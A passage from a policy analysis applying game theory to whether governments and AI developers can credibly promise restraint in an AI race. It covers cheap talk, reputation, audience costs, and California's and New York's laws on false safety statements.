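| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

A state with these payoffs should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If it starts out 60% sure, it races, but a fairly weak notice would change its mind. The notice needs a likelihood ratio of only 1.33, which it has if a rival that will hold back promises to do so 95% of the time and a rival that will race makes the same promise no more than 71% of the time.

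The game theorist Robert Aumann objected, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), that a state planning to race would make the promise too. In the table, such a state gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. A state therefore wants its rival to hold back whether or not it plans to race itself. The promise is self-committing but not self-signalling, and Aumann concluded that it conveys no information.

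Farrell and Rabin accept that this objection has force but suspect that talk would still do a lot to bring the two sides together. They compare it with price-fixing, where the offer "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine" faces the same objection, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its competitor to cut output. Competition law still discourages firms from having such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support the law.

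A more direct reply to Aumann's objection is that a state expecting its rival to believe the promise gets 4 by keeping it and only 3 by breaking it. Planning to race makes sense only if the state expects disbelief or its payoffs differ from those in the table. The objection is strongest if the sender has decided what to do before it speaks, and much weaker if it is waiting to see how its rival responds.

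AI strengthens the objection in one respect. If the main danger of a race is that someone loses control of a very powerful system, each additional racer increases that danger. Fear of this outcome makes mutual restraint attractive, but it also gives a state that intends to race another reason to want its rival to stop, and so to promise restraint falsely.

### Talk before an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, asked what talk can achieve when each side is unsure how much the other wants to arm. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it makes a small gain and its rival suffers a large loss. Building also has a cost, which each government knows only for itself. For a few governments, the committed racers, this cost is lower than the gain, so they build whatever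 happens. All the others would prefer that neither side built, but would build if they were sure the rival was going to.

Without talk, even a tiny share of governments committed to building weapons can cause an arms race. A government that is almost committed builds because it might be facing a committed one. A slightly more peaceful government builds because it might be facing either of these, and so on. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if costs are spread widely enough, every government builds, although nearly all of them would prefer that none did.

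They then let each government say "dove" or "hawk" before it decides whether to build. In the arrangement that holds, governments with high costs say "dove" and hold back if they hear "dove" in return. The very tough, including the committed racers, also say "dove", and then build. Only the fairly tough, in between, say "hawk". If both governments say "hawk", both hold back. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. An arrangement in which only peaceful governments said "dove" would collapse, because those keenest to build would say it too.

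The fairly tough admit what they are because they care most about matching the rival's choice, and saying "hawk" lets them know for certain what the rival will do. The others care more about keeping the rival from building, so they say "dove". When both governments have said "dove", neither is fairly tough, which breaks the chain of fear and lets the peaceful ones hold back from building.

As committed racers become very rare, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty almost to zero. *Very* rare is the important condition. Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 1 and a government left behind loses 2. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for their more peaceful equilibrium gives these results:

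| Share of governments that are committed racers | Both hold back | One builds alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88% | 5% |
| 1% | 68% | 12% |
| 3.7% | 47% | 8% |

In the remaining cases, both build. This equilibrium no longer exists above about 3.7%, or above about 1.2% if a government left behind loses 5 instead of 2. Talk of this kind therefore breaks down more easily when falling behind would be more dangerous.

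The word "dove" also reassures less than one might expect. Peaceful and very tough governments both say it every time, so it does not help the receiver tell them apart. It reassures only by ruling out fairly tough governments, which in the 1% case raises the probability that the rival is peaceful from 81% to 92%.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that whenever talk prevents some arms races, some peaceful governments will still be exploited, because a committed racer will never identify itself. Their example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. British leaders found Hitler's real strength hard to assess but thought trusting him was worth the risk, and he had no intention of keeping to the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström contrast this with 1912, when Britain sincerely tried to avoid a race in battleships and Germany openly took a hard line.

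The result requires both sides to talk and both to choose whether to arm, so it supports an exchange of notices better than a single notice. It is also hard to imagine two governments calling themselves hawks and then both standing down. The result does not apply if the gain from arming first is large, because the game is then likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, where Baliga and Sjöström say talking beforehand is useless.

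### Which game the AI race is

Whether a promise to hold back could work therefore depends largely on how racing alone compares with mutual restraint. In the trust dilemma above, racing alone is worth 3 and mutual restraint 4. If racing alone were worth 5, the same table would describe a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, is a trust dilemma. People justify racing by assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. On those same assumptions, Katzke and Futerman say, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. The developers might also lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if the developers kept control, whoever ran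 the system could gain overwhelming power at home.

The arguments about war and about losing control apply to any state. The argument about power at home is mainly about the fate of liberal democracy, and would probably be less persuasive in Beijing. Katzke and Futerman want a system for verifying that neither side has a superintelligence project, so they don't rely on words to solve the dilemma. They think such a project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. An algorithmic advance or a short training run would be much harder to distinguish.

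Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do not assume one game from the start. In their model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for everyone. Depending on how costly that catastrophe would be, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains and how uncertain the technology is, the states end up in one of four situations. A notice of a pause could make a difference in only one of them:

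| Situation | What the states do | What a notice of a pause could change |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Little, since both would pause anyway |
| Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma | Both race | Nothing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Possibly the outcome |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Little, since the laggard races anyway |

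Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level. This weakens the case for notices between Washington and Beijing, because Lim and Kok describe Chinese models as only slightly behind American ones. But Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for the winner, or moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, leaves more room for a stable pause. They think that room is limited now but growing, as more people come to fear losing control of AI.

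The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the answer depends on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be. Suppose winning alone and safely is worth 6, and mutual restraint is worth 4 as before. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 5.1 to a government that counts catastrophe as 0, so that government is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it counts catastrophe as −10, racing alone is worth only 3.6, less than mutual restraint, so it is in a trust dilemma as long as it would still rather race than be left behind.

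Washington and Beijing may make this calculation differently, and neither can see the other's figures. A government that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma is a committed racer in Baliga and Sjöström's sense. Their kind of talk can work only if each side thinks the chance that its rival is a committed racer is very small, perhaps a few per cent. The receiver in the earlier examples put the chance that the sender was hostile at 40%. If a hostile sender would race whatever its rival did, that is far too high for an exchange of promises to help.

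### Public and private messages

A sender can also choose who hears a notice. Farrell and Gibbons showed in 1989 that an uncheckable statement made publicly to two audiences may be credible even if neither would believe it in private. *Lobbying with two audiences*, which extends their model, calls this *mutual discipline*.

Suppose a developer says it has paused its most advanced training. The figures below show what it gains or loses if each audience believes it:

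| | Rival believes it | Investors believe it | Both believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has paused | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| The developer has not paused | +4 | −6 | −2 |

The developer always wants its rival to believe that it has paused training, so the rival learns nothing from a private message saying so. The developer never wants its investors to believe this, and would always tell them privately that work was continuing. Their belief in a pause would hurt it more if it were still training, because it would need their money to pay for the run. If it has to tell both audiences the same thing, it therefore gains from announcing a pause only when the pause is real. A public announcement can be honest even if nobody can check it and nobody would punish a lie. A laboratory with secret state funding has no investors to worry about, so its rival would not have this reason to believe its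 public announcement.

A second audience can also make a government dishonest when it would have told the truth in private. Suppose a government gains 3 if its rival believes a serious accident is serious, because the rival will then help, and loses 1 if the rival believes a trivial accident is serious. In private it tells the truth. But if its own voters would also hear the message, and it would lose 5 if they were alarmed, it does better by playing down even a serious accident. This favours a confidential line for accidents and public statements for pauses. Fear of leaks could still make confidential alerts less honest, because a government that expects its voters to read an alert within a week will write it with them in mind.

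These results apply to statements that nobody can verify. According to *Lobbying with two audiences*, mutual discipline disappears if the sender can certify what it says.

Farrell and Rabin note that each side in a negotiation often thinks secrecy is desirable but would change its mind if it knew what the other knew. A mediator can question both sides in confidence and pass on only part of their answers. For example, a neutral body could ask two governments whether a particular kind of model had escaped from their laboratories, and report the answers only if both said yes. Baliga and Sjöström leave open whether a mediator could also help prevent an arms race when committed racers are not rare.

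## The case from reputation and repeated dealing

The sceptics' argument does not fit Washington and Beijing because they will speak again, about tariffs and chips as well as AI. On some later occasion each will badly want the other to believe it, and having been caught in a lie would make that less likely. A false notification can therefore harm its sender even though sending it requires no sacrifice, but only later and only if the receiver discovers the lie.

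### Trust built on small matters

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied how people decide whether to trust an informant whose motives they do not know. *Honestly Dishonest*, a later economics paper, summarises his model. The informant is either a "friend", who wants what the listener wants, or an "enemy", who wants the opposite, and the two deal with each other a limited number of times. An enemy that lied at the first chance would lose its audience, so it may do better to tell the truth for a while. In Sobel's theory, an informant becomes credible only by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point it may benefit from using that credibility to deceive. During the Second World War, for example, German intelligence captured a Soviet spy network, the Red Orchestra, and used its radios to send Moscow reports, some of them accurate and important at first.

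Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through an example of this logic, which they think is also relevant to confidence-building measures. A board fills a post for five terms, one term at a time. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. An abler candidate is worth 1 in a term of good behaviour and 0 in a term of bad behaviour, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that this candidate prefers to behave well. If there were only one term, the board would choose the dull candidate. With five terms, it appoints the abler candidate for the first four, and that candidate behaves well in the first three whatever their preference. A candidate who prefers to behave badly does so half the time in the fourth term and always in the fifth.

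Three terms of good conduct leave the board's estimate at one in three, because a bad candidate would have behaved just as well. A fourth good term raises it to one in two, but only because half the bad candidates misbehave in that term. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for each of the first three terms and 2 for the fourth.

A record of accurate AI notices reassures a rival only if hostile senders are less likely than benign ones to build such a record. Suppose a government reports minor accidents, which the receiver can confirm some weeks later, and then denies that it is carrying out a major training run. The receiver starts with a 0.60 probability that the sender is benign and would slow its own programme at 0.75. If a hostile sender would report every accident truthfully in order to be believed about the run, a clean record leaves the estimate at 0.60. To raise it to 0.75, a clean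 record would have to be twice as likely from a benign sender as from a hostile one. If benign senders always report truthfully, half of all hostile senders would have to misreport an accident before the denial.

The receiver still benefits, since the accident reports were true. Salonen and Wiberg's board likewise does better not knowing its candidate's type than knowing that the type is bad. But Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind, exploitation typically follows the early trust-building and destroys trust from then on.

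### A reputation for honesty

The enemy in Sobel's model wants to mislead the listener about everything, but governments are rarely so consistent. Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, starts from the fact that a state may care a great deal about one dispute and hardly at all about the next. She models diplomacy as cheap talk between states that deal with each other indefinitely. A state caught bluffing over something minor would find it harder to communicate and would be less likely to get its way in the near future. It therefore has a reason to concede honestly on minor matters so that others believe it on major ones.

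Sartori's theory concerns disputes in which states are tempted to exaggerate their resolve. It also applies to reassurance if the sender can choose between making an honest statement and saying nothing. A government might declare "no such run" in months without one and refuse to comment in the others. Its silences would worry the rival, but it would have to accept that to keep its declarations credible.

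This kind of sender can be hostile and still credible. Beijing could think that Washington wanted a decisive strategic advantage and still believe its accident alerts, because Washington would need Beijing to believe the next alert too. For Sobel's listener, by contrast, one lie reveals that the sender is an enemy, and the listener then has no reason to believe anything else the sender says.

### When a lie pays

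A false notice can benefit the sender now but may lose it the receiver's trust later. Suppose the notice gains the sender *g* today, and the receiver's trust is worth *c* to the sender in every period it lasts, where a period might be three months. With discovery probability *q*, the receiver finds out *L* periods later and never trusts the sender again. The sender values a benefit next period only *δ* times as much as the same benefit now.

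An exposed liar loses *c* in period *L* and in every period after it. Seen from today, that loss is *c* × (*δ^L* + *δ^(L+1)* + …), which adds up to *c* × *δ^L* / (1 − *δ*). The sender suffers it only with probability *q*, so lying does not pay if

*g* < *q* × *δ^L* × *c* / (1 − *δ*)

With *c* = 1 and *δ* = 0.9, the right-hand side takes these values:

| Discovery probability | Discovery after 1 period | After 4 periods | After 8 periods |
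|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If a lie is certain to be discovered after one period, the liar gains overall only if the lie is worth more than nine periods of trust. That threshold falls to a little over two periods if the chance of discovery is 0.3 and discovery takes four periods.

These limits determine how much a notice should change the receiver's belief. Suppose a false denial is worth between 0 and 10 to a hostile sender, with every value equally likely, and a hostile sender that does not lie says nothing. A benign sender issues the denial 95% of the time, as before. At a limit of 9, only one hostile sender in ten would lie, and the denial raises the receiver's estimated probability that the sender is benign from 0.60 to 0.93. At a limit of 2, eight in ten would lie, and the estimate rises only to 0.64. For the estimate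 to reach 0.75, the limit must be at least 5.25, so with a delay of four periods the discovery probability must be at least 0.80.

The condition favors the notice, partly because it assumes that a caught liar never recovers, whereas Sartori expects the damage mainly in the near future. If the receiver forgives after five periods, the limit of 9 falls to 3.7 and the limit of 2 falls to 0.8.

It also assumes that the receiver acts on a lie as soon as it knows of one. Bils and colleagues model a spy that may have a secret source on a known adversary. The spy waits before acting on what it learns, so that it looks ignorant and the adversary acts more openly. A government that learned from an informant that a notice was false might pretend to believe it for the same reason. The sender would keep benefiting in the meantime, so *L* has to include this wait.

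And *c* is large only if the receiver already believes the sender. If Beijing ignores whatever Washington tells it about AI, Washington has no trust to lose, and even a tiny gain makes a lie worthwhile. The babbling equilibrium therefore still exists when the game is repeated. Repeated dealing makes it possible for two governments to do better, but they first have to start believing each other about something. Accidents are the most likely subject, because the receiver risks least by believing a false report about them.

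### Honest mistakes and undiscovered lies

The relay problem also weakens the deterrent. Suppose discovery takes one period and *q* is 0.3, which gives a limit of 2.7. If one honest notice in twenty is false because a developer misled its government, and the receiver treats every false notice as a lie, even an honest sender will eventually lose its reputation. It therefore has less reason to protect that reputation, and the limit falls to about 1.6.

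Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, study a sender whose private information is revealed only through a noisy signal at the end of each period. They find that concern for future credibility can fully replace a binding promise about how the sender will report only if the best such promise is to be honest. A government that would ideally mix many true notices with a few well-chosen false ones cannot fully rely on its reputation to make that policy credible.

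Some false notices are never discovered. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2024) study the value of a reputation when outsiders can see how a patient player acted but never learn what it knew at the time. Potential attackers may know, for example, that a state fought in half of past episodes, but not whether it was answering attacks or fighting at random. Luo and Wolitzky prove that the state can still build a reputation for answering attacks if fighting is relatively more appealing to it when it has detected an attack. If fighting is more appealing when there has been no attack, and others think it unlikely that the state is firmly committed to its policy, its record is of almost no use to it.

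A receiver of AI notices can learn something just by counting denials. Suppose it knows that a dangerous run is under way in about three months out of ten, and would stop listening to a sender that issued more than seven denials in ten months. If a true denial is worth 2 to the sender and a false one is worth 1, issuing all seven honestly brings 14, while using three of them to hide the run brings 11. If a false denial is worth 3, honesty still brings 14, but hiding the run brings 17.

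A hostile sender most wants calm when it has something to hide, so denials probably fit the second set of figures. Accident alerts are closer to the first set, because foreign help is worth more when the accident is real. So if *q* is near zero, a reputation can support alerts but will do little to support denials.

### A model of AI firms pacing themselves

In September 2026 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several competing firms voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

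In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms run a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. To *race* is to develop at full speed, and to *pace* is to keep level with safety, which carries no risk.

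If the risk of disaster is low, each firm would rather race, and no lasting restraint is possible. If the risk is high, the two firms can sustain pacing, and racing forever is no longer the best response to a rival that races. At intermediate levels, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing. In the intermediate case, the threat of permanent racing can sustain pacing. Both firms pace as long as the record shows that both have paced, and both race forever once either has raced.

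That threat depends on each firm being able to see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival sees a firm's internal model only when the firm puts it into use, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race unseen for the whole lag. If safety advances at half of full speed, a one-year lag gives a firm that cheats a lead equal to six months of full-speed work by the time its rival responds, and the rival can never close that gap if both then race. A longer lag makes breaking the arrangement more attractive, and pacing collapses once the lag exceeds a certain length.

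The length depends on the risk. Suppose racing raises a firm's own profits by roughly 25% a year and lowers its rival's by 15%, firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety again advances at half of full speed. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's condition for a constant risk then gives:

| Yearly risk of disaster while capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
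| Below 5% | None, since the firms race anyway |
| 6% | 7 months |
| 8% | 23 months |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 12.5% or more | Any lag |

Firms in this model send no notices. Each judges the other by the AI systems it deploys, and an assurance that "we are still pacing" would not shorten the lag, because a firm that was cheating would give it too. But a firm that gave the assurance falsely would expose itself when it released a system better than the assurance allowed. *q* may therefore be close to 1 for a commercial developer that intends to sell what it builds, with *L* equal to the time between training and release. A state programme that kept its best system secret would not be exposed in this way.

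Fudenberg and Koh's result also shows that the condition for honesty understates the importance of delay. In that condition, a longer *L* only postpones the punishment, but in their model it also increases the gain from lying. Suppose a lie brings the sender 1 in every period until discovery, and discovery is certain. If discovery comes after one period, the lie gains 1, which is below the limit of 9. If it comes after eight periods, the lie gains 5.7, which is above the limit of 4.3, so the sender does better by lying.

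The model describes firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China. It leaves out the losses a disaster would cause to people outside the two firms. A government that counted those losses would have more reason to pace, and could tolerate a longer lag.

### When the dealings may come to an end

Patell and Guest raise the most serious difficulty. States hold each other to their word through repeated dealings, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might outgrow the international system or stop caring how others treat it. If so, the threat of punishment after that point would not deter it from breaking its word.

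Game theorists call this the *endgame problem*. In the last of a fixed number of dealings, the sender has no future trust to protect, so it lies whenever lying benefits it. The receiver foresees this and ignores the message. The sender therefore has no trust to protect in the second-to-last dealing either, because the receiver will ignore its next message whatever it says now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier dealing, back to the first.

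One reply is that the argument requires each side to be certain of the other's aims. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added slight uncertainty about the players' payoffs to a game with a fixed end. Salonen and Wiberg explain that, with enough rounds, even a very small chance that a player is of a different type can sustain its reputation in all but the last few. Their own board knew there would be only five terms and still got at least three good ones.

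Reputation and repeated dealing make early notices reassuring even though rivals cannot check them. They do less for late notices, especially a denial about the training run that would give one state a decisive lead.

A better reply is that nobody knows when the end will come, or whether it will. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for one, or that it would last. To a sender with the same doubts, the end is a risk in each period and not a date. If dealings have a chance *h* of ending in any period, the sender should replace *δ* with *δ* × (1 − *h*):

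| Chance that dealings end in each period | Limit if discovery is certain after 1 period | Limit if *q* is 0.3 and discovery takes 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.02 |

Concern for reputation deters lying far less when discovery is slow and unlikely than when it is quick and certain. A sender that expects to dominate within a year, and knows that discovery takes at least that long, loses nothing by lying. This depends on the sender's own forecast, which the receiver cannot see. A state that expects to stay level or fall behind will need its reputation for longer, so on this ground a rival should find its notices more credible than the leader's, although the rival most needs to rely on the leader's.

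Patell and Guest add that even a dominant state would lose something by destroying its reputation, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it might have prospered as a respected power. They do not think this loss alone would make a promise credible.

### Changes of leader

A government's reputation becomes a less reliable guide to its behavior over time, because new people take office and the aims of those already there can change, especially as overwhelming power comes within reach. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift* problem. Suppose an honest record has made a receiver 90% sure that the sender is benign, but there is a one-in-four chance that new leaders have taken over, whom the receiver would consider 60% likely to be benign. The receiver's overall estimate should then be about 83%.

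Turnover also affects the sender. A leader who has eight periods left in office and does not care what happens to successors will count only the trust lost before leaving. That cuts the limit of 9 to 4.7 and the limit of 2 to 0.7.

Patell and Guest reply that officials who meet regularly can renew an assurance, and each renewal gives the rival a little new evidence that the other side's aims have not changed. This helps when aims shift gradually but would help less when they shift suddenly, because a leader who had just decided to exploit an advantage would also renew the assurance.

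Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, treated a firm's reputation as separate from the people who earn it, so it can outlast them. An owner near retirement still protects the firm's name if a buyer will pay for it. Heads of government cannot sell their office, and a departing president may even be glad to leave a rival party with the consequences of a damaged reputation. Career diplomats and the officials who would staff an incident channel have longer horizons. Their reputations could make the accident alerts they write more credible, but would do less for statements of national intentions that others decide.

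### From small matters to large ones

A long record of true notices is reassuring only to the extent that a hostile sender would have been tempted to lie. Suppose a receiver has verified 20 routine notices, and a hostile sender would have had a 2% chance of lying in each. The record has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the estimated probability that the sender is benign from 0.60 to 0.69. A single true notice that a hostile sender would have falsified half the time has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.75.

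Sobel's theory makes the difficulty worse, because it implies that a hostile sender saving its credibility for one great lie will tell the truth even when a moderately large lie would benefit it. The receiver can therefore be sure of a notice only when the stakes are no higher than those over which the sender has already passed up a chance to lie. Some scholars of deterrence go further and argue that states give little weight to a rival's record and look instead at the interests and military power in the current dispute.

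Sartori argues, by contrast, that states build a reputation for honesty in less important disputes so that it will help them in more important ones. Her argument is strongest if no single matter outweighs all the rest. That may be true of accidents, which vary in severity but will probably recur. It is less plausible for a training run that might settle the whole competition, because the sender would have nothing more important to save its reputation for.

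### Whose reputation it is

When Washington relays a developer's false statement, Beijing may hold it against the developer, the president or the United States. Patell and Guest allow that a record of restraint can belong to a state or to individual officials, while Kreps attaches reputation to a firm. Which of them Beijing blames affects how strongly anyone wants to protect the reputation at stake.

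Suppose Beijing keeps one record for the whole United States, and five American developers benefit equally from being believed. A developer that misleads its government gets the whole gain from the lie but bears only a fifth of the lost trust, while the honest developers bear the rest. The misleading developer's limit falls from 9 to 1.8 if discovery is quick and certain, and from 2 to 0.4 if it is slow and unlikely. Chinese military writers kept something like this single record when they treated a private laboratory's abilities as part of American state power.

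If Beijing kept a separate record of each developer's honesty, each would bear the full loss from its own lies. But a government's notice would then have to name the laboratory whose word it relied on, and the rival would need enough past dealings with that laboratory to judge it. A firm can also merge, change its name or hand its work to a new company. The United States cannot easily do any of these things, so a record attached to the state lasts longest, even though the people and firms that could damage that record have the least reason to protect it.

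## The case from audience costs and other costs of a false notice

The third case for believing a notice that the rival cannot check rests on the penalties for lying, which voters, allies, regulators and courts can impose as well as the rival. A fine or a lost election falls on whoever told the lie, even if the rival blames the whole country. Such penalties can also restrain a sender that has no reputation for honesty to lose.

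### Tying hands and sinking costs

An *audience cost* is the penalty a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for being seen to go back on a public statement. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways a leader can make a threat or promise believable. The first, *tying hands*, relies on audience costs, because the leader speaks in public so that audiences at home will punish a retreat. The second, *sinking costs*, is to do something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. The leader bears a sunk cost whether or not they keep the commitment, but bears an audience cost only after breaking it.

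According to *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on tying one's own hands (Reiter, 2025), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed the idea in the 1950s, when the United States wanted rivals to believe that it would go to war for its interests around the world.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because the opponent would not believe a signal that a bluffer would be willing to send. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops sends both kinds of signal at once, since it costs money and improves the chance of winning. Bluffing is possible in his model. Fearon found it puzzling that real leaders sometimes seem to get away with bluffs.

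The historical evidence for audience costs is thin. Marc Trachtenberg studied a dozen great-power crises and found hardly any in which they mattered much. Survey evidence supports the theory more. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that both hand-tying and sunk-cost signals influenced how Israeli legislators judged a state's resolve.

Most of this work concerns threats. If a leader threatens to fight and the rival does not back down, everyone soon sees whether the leader sends troops. No comparable event shows the public whether the statement "we are conducting no such run" was true.

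### Two more kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. These differences allow four combinations, two of which Fearon had not covered.

*Installment costs* come later, and the sender pays them in any case. If the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's soil, the construction is a sunk cost and the years of upkeep are installment costs. *Reducible costs* come at once, but the sender can recover some or all of them by doing what it said it would do. Bomb shelters are expensive, for example, but a government that carries out its threat of war recovers some of the expense in lives and property saved. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for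 casualties. This was one of the main pieces of intelligence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received just before he proposed a settlement. Preparing hospitals would have saved lives in a war, though it would not have helped the United States to win.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples are mostly policies, but each suggests a way to attach a cost to a notice:

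| Cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example | A notice with this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | A president says on television that no American laboratory is training a model to attack power grids |
| Sunk | At once, in any case | Large investments in testing facilities | A government announces a defensive run and builds a costly centre for testing defensive models |
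| Installment | Later, in any case | Tools to account for the chips in data centres | A government announces a pause and undertakes to audit the idle chips every month for five years |
| Reducible | At once, but recoverable | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | A developer announces a harmless run, pays to make the model interpretable, and earns the money back by selling it for the stated purpose |

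If the rival sees the results of the chip audit, it can check the notice, and the audit's findings matter far more than its cost. Otherwise, the rival has only received another statement. Another weakness of installment costs, Quek notes, is that the sender may stop paying them. The sender may then need to tie its hands to make its promise of future payments believable.

CSET also warned that companies may view these costs differently from governments, and that openness meant as a signal can conflict with security. A developer might regard the testing centre as ordinary product development, in which case it has given up very little.

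### Why spending money does not separate the types

A hostile sender may gain more than a benign one from a reassuring notice. Suppose being believed is worth 2 to a benign sender and 6 to a hostile one. Each must pay a sunk cost to send the notice:

| Sunk cost | Benign sender | Hostile sender | What a notice would tell the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends it | Sends it | Nothing |
| 4 | Stays silent | Sends it | That the sender is hostile |
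| 8 | Stays silent | Stays silent | Nobody sends one |

Any cost high enough to deter the hostile sender would already deter the benign one. At a cost of 4, the notice would become a warning sign, and once the rival understood this, the hostile sender would stop sending it. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since both types incur them.

A sunk cost can still distinguish a benign sender from a hostile one if it is higher for the hostile sender. A six-month pause might reduce a benign sender's payoff by 1.5 and that of a sender racing for a decisive lead by 7. In that case only the benign sender would pause. But the rival has to see that the pause is real and that the work has not moved to another building, because a hostile sender that announces a pause but keeps working avoids the loss of 7.

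A penalty that falls only on liars has no such drawback, because an honest sender loses nothing. Let *A* be the size of the penalty, measured in the same units, and let *q* again be the discovery probability. A hostile sender that lies gains 6 and expects to lose *qA*, so it stays silent if *qA* is greater than 6. If discovery is certain, any *A* above 6 is enough. If *q* is 0.2, *A* must exceed 30, which is five times the gain from lying. If *q* is 0.01, *A* must exceed 600.

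Real penalties also fall on senders who make honest mistakes. With *qA* just above 6, a benign sender that expected more than a third of its notices to prove false would also stop sending them. If it expected one in ten to be false, it would still send them, but the expected penalty would reduce its gain from 2 to 1.4. Exempting honest mistakes would solve this problem, but liars would then claim that their false notices were honest mistakes.

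Audience costs and reputation add together to deter lies. In the earlier example, with a discovery probability of 0.3 and a delay of four periods, the trust at stake was enough to deter lies worth up to about 2. To deter a lie worth 6, a penalty that arrived after the same delay would have to cover only the remaining 4. The penalty would need to be about 20, compared with about 30 without reputation.

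### An audience cannot punish a lie it never sees

For most AI events the difficulty is *q*. An audience is also less likely than the receiver to discover a lie. Beijing might learn from a spy that an American notice was false and keep quiet to protect the spy. If it did accuse Washington, American voters might not believe it. If Beijing has a 0.2 chance of finding out, makes half its discoveries public and convinces voters half the time, the discovery probability that matters for audience costs is 0.05, and the penalty must exceed 120.

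Employees are the most likely source of a leak that the public would believe. Suppose each person who knows of a secret run has a 1% chance of revealing it while the lie still matters, independently of the others:

| People who know | Chance that someone reveals it | Penalty needed to deter a lie worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 53 |
| 50 | 39% | 15 |
| 200 | 87% | 7 |

Falsely denying a large training run is fairly risky because the engineers, operators and managers it needs could disclose it. An algorithmic advance that a dozen people understand is much easier to hide. Employees are also less independent than the table assumes. A company can choose loyal people for secret work, and if the work belongs to a government, anyone who discloses it may go to prison.

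Legislators might also find out, but Patell and Guest describe how few are allowed to know about the most secret American programmes. The defence secretary can restrict information about some weapons programmes to a few leaders and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances the president can report a covert action to only eight members of Congress, and can renew that restriction after 180 days. These people could know about a secret AI run without knowing that a diplomat had denied it to Beijing. Even if they knew both facts, secrecy rules would prevent them from telling voters.

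Patell and Guest suggest narrowing these exceptions and requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, so that more people could object to an abuse of AI power. They caution that rivals might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were coming.

### State laws against false statements

Regulators and courts have powers that voters lack. They can demand documents and impose a penalty even if the public takes no interest. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws ban certain false statements by *frontier developers*, which are companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table draws on the full texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible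 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Banned statements | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | The same |
| Further ban for large developers | False statements about following their own published safety frameworks | The same |
| Exemption | Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | The same |
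| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

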